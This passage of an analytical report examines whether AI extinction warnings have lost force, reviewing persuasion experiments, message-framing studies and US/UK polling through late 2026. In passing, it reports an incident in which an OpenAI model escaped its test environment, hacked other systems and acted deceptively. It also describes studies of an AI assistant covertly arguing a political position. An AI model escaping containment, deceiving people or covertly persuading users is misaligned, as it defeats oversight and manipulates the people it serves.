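Supporters consistently believed the scientists' claims more than the sceptics', but seeing a claim once before made either kind more believable to them. In the second experiment, their ratings of the sceptics' claims rose from just below the middle of the scale to just above it. Even the 36 people whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about climate change found sceptics' claims they had already seen more believable than new ones (3.50 compared with 2.97). The effect looks somewhat smaller for the sceptics' claims than for the scientists', although the difference was not statistically significant.

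A campaigner who opens every talk by quoting the claim that AI is "just autocomplete" to refute it may therefore be making the claim more believable to her own supporters. The experiments don't show whether this happens, because they presented the claims without refuting them. Jiang and colleagues recommend repeating true claims, even to people who already agree, and not repeating false ones.

That advice is harder to follow for a forecast of human extinction from AI than for climate science, because nobody yet knows whether the forecast is true. Supporters who find the forecast more convincing after hearing it again have gained no new evidence. People who hear the warning mainly from one another could become very sure of it through repetition, then be surprised by how weak their case sounds to an outsider.

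### Supporters who are exhausted

Some supporters do complain of fatigue. In an online discussion of AI risk, a biomedicine graduate wrote that audiences can take only so many dire warnings, pickets and cold calls before they become overwhelmed or dismissive. The graduate had read about the subject almost constantly since the 2023 extinction statement, admired the campaigners and thought the danger might be the most important issue of the decade, but had suffered repeated bouts of severe anxiety and depression over it.

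One person's testimony cannot show how common the experience is, but it does show that a supporter can be exhausted without having changed their mind. The complaint was mostly about helplessness, which sounds much more like fear without efficacy than boredom. The graduate thought ordinary people lose heart because they see no way to influence what happens, and wanted campaigners to talk more about their victories.

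Activists can also burn out, which is different from tiring of a message. A volunteer who has spent three years ringing MPs might be worn down by lost votes, quarrels with other volunteers and too many evenings away from home, yet still read every new article about AI with interest. A questionnaire about message fatigue would not detect her burnout. Experiments on repetition measure how people respond to messages they receive, so they are little help in predicting when activists will give up.

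Ma's survey of participants before the first message suggests that concerned people don't usually avoid the news to protect themselves. The most active people scored 2.36 for avoiding climate information, and the least active scored 3.13. But anyone whom climate news had already driven away might no longer have counted as active. A campaign that surveys its current subscribers has the same problem, because the people who tired of it most have already unsubscribed.

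## What have experiments with AI-risk messages found?

People who read or watch a single warning about catastrophic AI risk tend to rate the danger higher immediately afterwards. When they compare messages, though, they find extinction less compelling than nearer harms such as lost jobs or environmental damage. The experiments provide much less evidence about repetition, because the researchers did not send anyone AI warnings over a period of weeks or check later whether the changes in opinion lasted.

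### Does one warning change people's minds?

Some of the earliest tests were simple before-and-after surveys. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* (2023), Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each in a sample of Americans and Dutch people. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read a news article or watched a video, and then answered the same questions again. The material included a video of Elon Musk's "last warning", a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears and a 500-word explainer from Vox. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

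Georgiadis also asked people to list events that could cause human extinction, with the most probable first. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of people ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. But more than 90% had not mentioned AI beforehand, so almost no one could have ranked it lower afterwards. The surveys also had no control group, and participants could easily guess which answer the researcher hoped for, because they were asked about human extinction both before and after seeing material about AI.

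Noah Wilson's pilot study made guessing even easier by asking people directly how much a text had changed their minds. 100 Americans, 20 of them Wilson's friends and relatives, each spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

A story about humans gradually losing control did better than a summary of expert opinion, an analogy for superintelligence or an explanation of how AI systems take their goals literally, but the differences between the four texts could easily have been chance (p = 0.18 for concern). Wilson interprets the effect size of f = 0.228 as a moderate impact on concern. However, f measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much any of them worried people.

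In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions of it, and found that it hardly does. To check that one reading session could change anybody's mind, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday packet" of excerpts from three articles about severe AI risks. The 97 Americans who passed a comprehension test came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

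The evidence that views about society changed was overwhelming, since the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had moved than if they had not. For safety testing, the ratio was only 37. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the second set may simply have led to gloomier answers. If the loss of confidence in testing is real, it should worry campaigners who want governments to require safety tests, because the articles would have made the threat seem larger while reducing confidence in one of the main remedies.

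*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides much better evidence that warnings change beliefs, because it included a control group that saw no headlines. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to the control group or to read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about either AI as an existential threat, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in writing quality.

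The extinction headlines modestly raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Many participants had presumably seen similar headlines in the year after the 2023 extinction statement, but five more headlines still had some effect on them.

### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

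Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this claim. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with seeing no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few results would look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values allow for this.

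| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How much immediate harms would matter | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
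| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely immediate harms are | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results about immediate harms suggests that extinction headlines distract people from those harms. In May, people who had seen the headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in June. In February, the same kind of headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, so worry about one danger may sometimes spread to others.

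People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about the same. The scale was probably too short to show how much worse participants consider human extinction than harms such as biased lending decisions. Someone who gave job losses an 8 could give extinction only two points more.

The ratings let respondents express high concern about both present and long-term harms, whereas newspaper editors have limited front-page space and regulators have fixed budgets. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the limited claim that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract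 individuals. It leaves open whether those warnings affect what institutions fund, study and regulate.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development. This would have been a useful measure of action, but their main article gives no petition results.

### Does fear or hope create more support for action?

Fearful messages seem to be better at convincing people that AI is dangerous, while hopeful ones may increase support for regulation as much or more. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or humans lost control of it. The fearful article covered only these risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from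 fear to hope.

The fearful article raised people's sense of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Among the fearful article's readers, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it as extremely low was a third of the control group's. The fearful article might have had a larger effect if people had found it as credible as the hopeful one.

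Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support. Average support was highest for the hopeful article, but the differences between articles were not significant. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation, but belief that regulation would work seemed to matter more. The hopeful article made regulation seem more effective, which would explain how it could increase support about as much as the fearful one while frightening people less. This is roughly what Witte's model would predict.

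The fearful article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Fear made people more favourable to a pause, and hope made them less so. A reader who has just learned that researchers are making progress may see little reason to pause. A hopeful article could therefore increase support for a regulator but reduce support for a pause, which would be a problem for a campaign that wants both.

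Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were also more willing than the control group to look for information about AI risk or start a conversation about it, but these effects were small. The survey measured what people intended to do over the next six months, not what they did.

The evidence about efficacy is weaker than the comparison between the articles and the control group. Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not readers' beliefs about whether regulation works, and someone who already likes regulation will probably also think it works. Because each emotion had only one article, the writing or the examples could also explain some of the differences, as the director of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out in a reply to the dissertation. Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A better experiment would give everyone the same frightening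 article and vary only a paragraph about whether a licensing law would work.

### Which dangers do people find most compelling?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI dangers on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, with three on each topic. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

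Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also scored well, and more consistently. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called MaxDiff, prevents people from giving every message the top rating. But it measures only how messages compare with one another. A message about jobs could rank first and one about extinction last whether all 18 messages alarmed people or none did.

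Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about jobs and children have the highest potential to mobilise people. They wanted to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded which messages people chose, not whether anyone took either action.

The message most people prefer may not be the one that prompts the most action, because campaigns rely on unusually committed people. Suppose 1,000 people compare a message about jobs with one about extinction, and 800 prefer the one about jobs. If 20 of those 800 care enough to write to their representative, and 50 of the other 200 do, the extinction message produces more than twice as many letters despite being less popular. These figures are invented, and the real ones could just as well favour jobs. MaxDiff scores cannot show which message would produce more letters.

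The researchers' own focus groups give another reason for doubt. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger of losing them with political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. It is also unclear why extinction scored low. One reason Trippenbach and colleagues suggest is that people avoid reminders of death, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

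There is experimental evidence that a message's effect on attitudes does not always predict its effect on action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people talked to chatbots about petitions on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. The conversations increased the share who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But across the many versions the researchers tried, the effect on people's opinion of a petition was uncorrelated with the effect on signatures.

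A British trial came closer to measuring action on AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, describes a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The researchers measured how willing the 3,467 participants were to act after reading about AI harms. On their index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score is exactly 100, so the researchers probably rescaled the index. If so, the scores do not mean that extinction would move only about a seventh as many people to act as environmental harm would.

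More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is a better measure than a preference between messages, but the essay gives only the overall figure, so it doesn't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction. The essay also misdescribes one of the three psychological barriers in Trippenbach and colleagues' paper, so its second-hand account of the trial may be imprecise too.

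Even so, extinction messages came last in two countries under two different methods, so it is fairly likely that the general public finds them less compelling than the alternatives. The results agree much less on which message works best. Messages about jobs came first in America but did only moderately well in Britain, and Trippenbach and colleagues tested no messages about environmental harm. Social Change Lab had sought money for similar studies in both countries, each with eight conditions. An American version would help to show whether the countries differ or the studies just tested different messages.

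The essay argues that the trial's results match what happens outside experiments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a proposed data centre in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures and ended the project. But signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march, and the people in Pennsylvania faced a specific decision that their signatures could change. Their success may owe as much to efficacy as to the kind of harm they feared.

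### Does it help to tell a story about one victim?

How a campaign describes a danger may matter as well as which danger it chooses. In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI danger, such as a harmful chatbot, a deepfake or the design of chemical weapons. For each danger, some people read about an individual victim and others about statistics on its scale. Both versions increased concern, but the one about a victim increased it significantly more. People also found that version more vivid, which appeared to explain the difference.

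Extinction has no identifiable victim, because it has not happened and would affect everyone. But the most compelling story in the experiment was about a hypothetical future victim of a nerve agent that AI had helped to design. A campaigner could similarly write about what losing control of AI would do to one family. Readers would need to know that the family was invented, and nobody has tested whether such a story would make them believe in the risk of extinction or merely care about the family.

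Trippenbach and colleagues got a worse result from a very short story. One of their mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. They concluded that vivid but detached storytelling persuades people less than a plain statement of a tangible risk. But one sentence gives a reader little time to care about the speaker, and people compared it directly with messages about losing their jobs, so the two results may both be right.

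### Can a real incident make the danger plausible?

Many AI warnings rely on the standing of the people who give them. The research firm Engagious found that this did not work on conservatives in its focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, held on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part.

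In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizeable effect, and that people no longer saw warnings of future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

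The second script added more than a real example, so the example may not fully explain the improvement. The script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI is making people stupider, which had done poorly, with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. People who have just agreed with the speaker about a present harm may be more willing to believe the next claim. Participants mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek* after hearing the new script, so the familiar films may have helped too.

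Focus groups are also small, and people in them influence one another. The topline names no client and gives no group sizes or dial scores, so readers cannot tell how large "sizeable" was or whether chance could explain it. Engagious wrote both the main script, which it calls "pro-safety", and the "techno-optimistic" script used for comparison. The optimistic arguments did badly, but supporters of rapid AI development might have written better ones.

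Participants in the first round supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This result may matter more to campaigners than how the scripts compared. If it holds in a proper survey, people could support much of a campaign's programme without accepting its forecast of catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to these specific measures than to "more regulation" in general.

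The leaders' warnings may have failed with conservatives because of wear-out, since people had heard such warnings for three years. Or conservatives may never have believed them, perhaps because they distrust technology executives or find it odd that someone would warn about a product he continues to build. To tell these explanations apart, Engagious would have needed to run the same script in 2023.

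### How long would the effects last?

The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long its articles and videos affected people, but it cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. More recent experiments on political persuasion have found larger losses. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot, and 36% to 42% of the chatbot's immediate effect remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 at follow-up, and the effect of talking to a human persuader fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

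These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the increase in the Observatory's surveys could disappear. The average estimate of extinction risk rose by 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%.

| Share of the effect that lasts | Rise remaining | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3.4 points | 16.9% |
| 36% to 42% | 2.4 to 2.9 points | 15.9% to 16.4% |
| About one seventh | 1.0 point | 14.5% |

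The real figure could fall outside this range because reading an article is different from arguing with a chatbot. Opinions about extinction may also be easier to change than familiar political views, and easier to change back, because fewer people have thought about the subject.

A campaign could try to replace the lost effect by repeating the warning. The most relevant long experiment concerned universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave people an AI assistant that covertly argued for or against the policy over eight weeks. The assistant had little effect on their views, but only 44% of the people assigned to this treatment had even one conversation in which it argued its side. The average for everyone assigned to it was 1.2 such conversations.

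That result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of hearing an argument many times. It does show that eight weeks of campaigning can produce few exposures when people are free to talk about something else.

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human or an algorithmic manager. When the researchers surveyed the workers weeks later, this experience had made little difference to their views on using AI in government decisions. Factual information about the technology could change those views significantly. This is slight evidence against the idea that people need personal experience before an argument about AI can change their views, although working for an algorithm is very different from fearing that AI will kill everyone.

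### What can one exposure reveal about wear-out?

A single-exposure experiment can show that a message has not worn out completely. Participants in these studies had lived through months or years of AI warnings, yet extinction headlines still changed beliefs in 2024 and the Doomsday packet changed opinions in early 2026.

A lack of effect is much harder to interpret, because the audience may be tired of the message, may already believe it or may never have found it convincing. Asking how much people have heard before helps a little. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, people who knew the subject well changed their estimates less than newcomers did. But people choose how much to read about AI, so those who have read a lot differ from newcomers in other ways too.

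Like the older laboratory studies, these experiments probably underestimate wear-out, because participants have to take in the message. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test.

Researchers could learn much more by repeating a single-exposure experiment every year with the same messages and new participants. They would need to look at both groups' average ratings, because the difference between the groups can disappear in two ways. In this invented example, people rate AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe from 1 to 5:

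| | No warning, 2024 | Warning, 2024 | No warning, 2027 | Warning, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public has absorbed the message | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| The message has lost its force | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The warning could have no effect in 2027 for two reasons. People who have not just read it may already be as worried as those who have, which would mean the campaign has succeeded, or reading it may no longer worry anyone. Other events could also change the ratings, so researchers would want to include messages about a different AI risk for comparison.

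Hoes and Gilardi unintentionally came close to this design. They used new participants in each experiment, and extinction headlines had nearly the same effect in June 2024 as in February. But four months is a short time, and the two figures are not quite comparable because participants rated one randomly chosen statement in the first experiment and all of the statements in the third.

Detecting a decline would take a fairly large sample. If a warning's effect fell by half between two yearly rounds, from a d of 0.3 to 0.15, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of two groups per round for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The total would be about 5,600 people, roughly half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Such a study would show whether the public as a whole had become less responsive to the warning, but only an experiment that sends some people more warnings than others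 could show whether repetition was the cause.

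## Has public concern about AI worn out as the warnings multiplied?

Public concern about AI has not worn out so far. Depending on the question, Americans are about as worried as they were in 2023 or more worried. Concern dipped in some polls in 2024 and 2025 but recovered while the warnings continued. Far more people saw the latest famous warning than saw the earlier ones. A bigger problem for campaigners is that few voters treat AI as one of their main issues.

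### How far each warning reached

Lichtenberg gives most of the figures in this table, and Forlini gives the latest count for Coxon.

| Date | Warning | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to speak freely about AI risk | Newspaper interview, no view count |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | About 1 million views in two days |
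| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development | Open letter, no view count |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | Over 150 million views in two days |

In March 2026, these figures would have looked like wear-out. Sharma had warned that "the world is in peril", and his post had drawn about a sixth as many views as Leike's. Six months later, Coxon's post drew about 150 times as many views as Sharma's over a similar period. A campaigner who had given up on resignation posts in the spring would have underestimated how much attention they could still attract.

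The counts are rough. Leike's post had two years to collect views, and one person can account for several views. Lichtenberg writes of "over 100 million accounts", but nobody knows how many people saw Coxon's post, or how many of them read it.

### How concern has changed since 2021

If the public had tired of AI warnings, concern might have fallen in polls that repeat the same question every year. Or concern might have stayed level but stopped changing in response to new warnings. A level trend is harder to interpret than a fall because, without the warnings, concern might have dropped as people got used to chatbots.

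Polls that repeat a question are the best evidence, but Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare. These are the main series for American adults, in percentages:

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | | 40 | | 31 | 39 |
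| The same, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) | | | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | | | | | 44 | 55, then 53 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | | | 46 | 36 | | |

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) has the longest series. Concern jumped 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Hinton left Google the following May, so nobody can tell how much of the jump came from the product and how much from the warnings. Pew conducted its latest interviews on June 22–28, 2026, more than two months before Coxon's post.

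Two of the other series look more like wear-out at first. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. YouGov found in 2023 that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In a late 2024 YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of 1,110 adults were. Chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point fall in samples of these sizes.

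People may have tired of the warnings in those years. They may also have found ChatGPT useful for tasks like writing emails and seen no catastrophe. Gallup's harm figure fell only temporarily and was back to 39% in 2026, in a survey that also predates Coxon's post. If repetition had caused the fall, a year with several more warnings should have lowered the figure further.

Young adults' views have changed most. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), their concern has kept rising, as has worry about job losses. Young people spend more time online than older people, so they have probably seen more AI warnings than most. In a 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36% of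 the public as a whole. Familiarity may not have caused their worry, but these figures show no sign that the people who hear most about AI are the first to stop being concerned.

According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of people expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. The increase in pessimism may therefore have come more from undecided people forming an opinion than from optimists changing theirs.

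Of these questions, only YouGov's is about extinction. People might expect AI to do more harm than good for other reasons, such as higher electricity bills. In the same 11 months, the share of Quinnipiac respondents who said AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. General concern might therefore have recovered without any warnings about catastrophe.

### Did Coxon's post change opinion?

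Coxon posted on September 8, 2026, so only polls with later interviews can include any reaction to him. The clearest before-and-after comparison is a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since pollsters began asking the question in March.

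The poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's did too, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so a three-point rise could easily be chance. In Quinnipiac's poll of September 24–27, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, down two points from March.

The post had 150 million views but surprisingly little measurable effect, though a real effect could have been too small for these polls to detect. If a third of adults saw the post or news about it, and a tenth of them changed their answer, the national figure would rise by about three points, which is the change that Ipsos found and could not distinguish from chance. People may also have become more worried about extinction without changing their minds about AI's impact on society today. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry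 after that week's warnings.

The September polls are better evidence that people were still paying attention. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but such a high figure would be unlikely if the public had stopped listening to AI warnings.

### Liberals and conservatives have moved apart

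A national average can stay roughly level even as one group becomes more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If liberals made up a quarter of adults and nobody else changed, their 19-point increase would raise the national figure by only about five points.

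YouGov published this comparison around the time of Coxon's post, so it is unclear whether the rise among liberals includes any reaction to him. The comparison also leaves out the years in between. Since concern in the whole population was ten points lower in late 2024, conservatives may have become less worried and then more worried again.

The divide seems to be fairly new. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey from August 2023 in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews on September 18–21, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of Independents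 and 29% of Republicans. These three surveys asked different questions, so they only suggest when the divide opened. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives are stronger evidence that it opened.

Democrats may have more reasons than Republicans to dislike AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll from late September in which the parties differed sharply over whether the government should prioritise limiting AI's environmental harm. Someone who already resents AI for its electricity use may be readier to believe that it could kill people. Hoes and Gilardi found a similar effect in reverse, in which extinction headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of immediate harm.

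Concern among conservatives has stayed level rather than declined, so this is not wear-out in the strict sense. But three years of additional warnings seem not to have raised their concern, which fits the scepticism Engagious found in its conservative focus groups. If AI becomes as partisan as climate change, So and Song's experiment suggests that further repetition could start to tire conservatives while encouraging liberals.

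Democrats and Republicans still agree on much about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and similar shares of both wanted the government to prioritise keeping it under human control. In the same poll, 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well, and in a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% agreed with neither party's AI policies. Many voters may therefore not yet have a party position to follow.

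### Why polls on extinction give such different answers

The most widely quoted figure from September comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI's threat to human survival. It would be a mistake to compare this with YouGov's 46% from 2023 and conclude that concern had risen by 27 points. The wording matters too much:

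| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Think human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

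It is much easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end" of humanity. The third figure, from YouGov, is lower than the second, even though its question covers other technologies as well as AI. The gap of about three years between the surveys may partly explain this, but naming AI may also bring more frightening images to mind.

Questions about concern are also ambiguous because people may answer based on how bad an outcome would be or how likely it is. Denise, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in twenty, says she is "very" concerned because it would be so terrible. Her neighbour gives the same odds but says he is "not very" concerned because it probably won't happen. A pollster would count them on opposite sides although they agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

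News coverage can add to the confusion. On September 16, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) both covered polling, and the latter said about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk". Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a poll by Politico. If all three were reporting the same poll, as seems likely, the coverage went from describing a "moderate risk" to calling most Americans "terrified" within two days.

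People who say they fear AI also do not necessarily fear autonomous AI, the threat that most extinction warnings describe. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans did worry that AI would act on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow its development rather than stop it.

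### Concern has not made AI a leading issue

People can expect a catastrophe and still vote on other issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

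That leaves about 2% of voters who both gave AI priority and thought extinction likely. So only about a third of the voters who gave AI priority thought extinction likely (2 ÷ 6), compared with just over a quarter of everyone else (25 ÷ 94). Rounding makes the first fraction very uncertain, but it suggests that expecting AI to end humanity is not why most people who vote on AI do so. Worry about jobs is an obvious alternative explanation. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report, found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

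Senior congressional staff also thought AI mattered little to voters. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), they chose the three issues they expected to matter most in the midterm elections. In April, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centres.

Interest may have grown after September, but the available polls cannot prove it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of October 8–12 in which 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote. This looks like a huge increase on 6%, but The Argument's respondents could choose only two issues. The five issues that EconoTimes lists from the AP-NORC survey have these shares:

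| Issue | Named it among the most important |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| Iran war | 64% |
| AI | 35% |

These percentages add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three issues, counting only these. Almost all of the 35% who named AI could consider it only their fourth or fifth concern. Still, more than a third of adults were willing to say AI mattered to their vote, so campaigners have more concern to build on than you would expect from the summer's 6%.

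On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). All other issues, including AI, shared the remaining three in ten. Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, and the share naming it reached a new high in early October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026). An AI campaign has to compete with these concerns for votes, however persuasive its warnings are.

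AI has never been a leading issue for the public, so its low salience is not evidence of wear-out. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI more important to voters.

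Data centres may be a partial exception, because people can see them being built. In the October Gallup survey that EconoTimes describes, 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. In September's Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. People who vote against data centres are not necessarily voting to prevent extinction, though a candidate may take up both causes to win their votes.

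### Why did Coxon's post spread?

Coxon was less senior than Hinton or Leike, and his argument was not new, but his colleagues quickly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agreed that researchers earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to Axios, Hubinger's support gave the warning far greater impact. Some readers took the post as a sales pitch before Anthropic's stock market flotation, and their objections probably spread it further.

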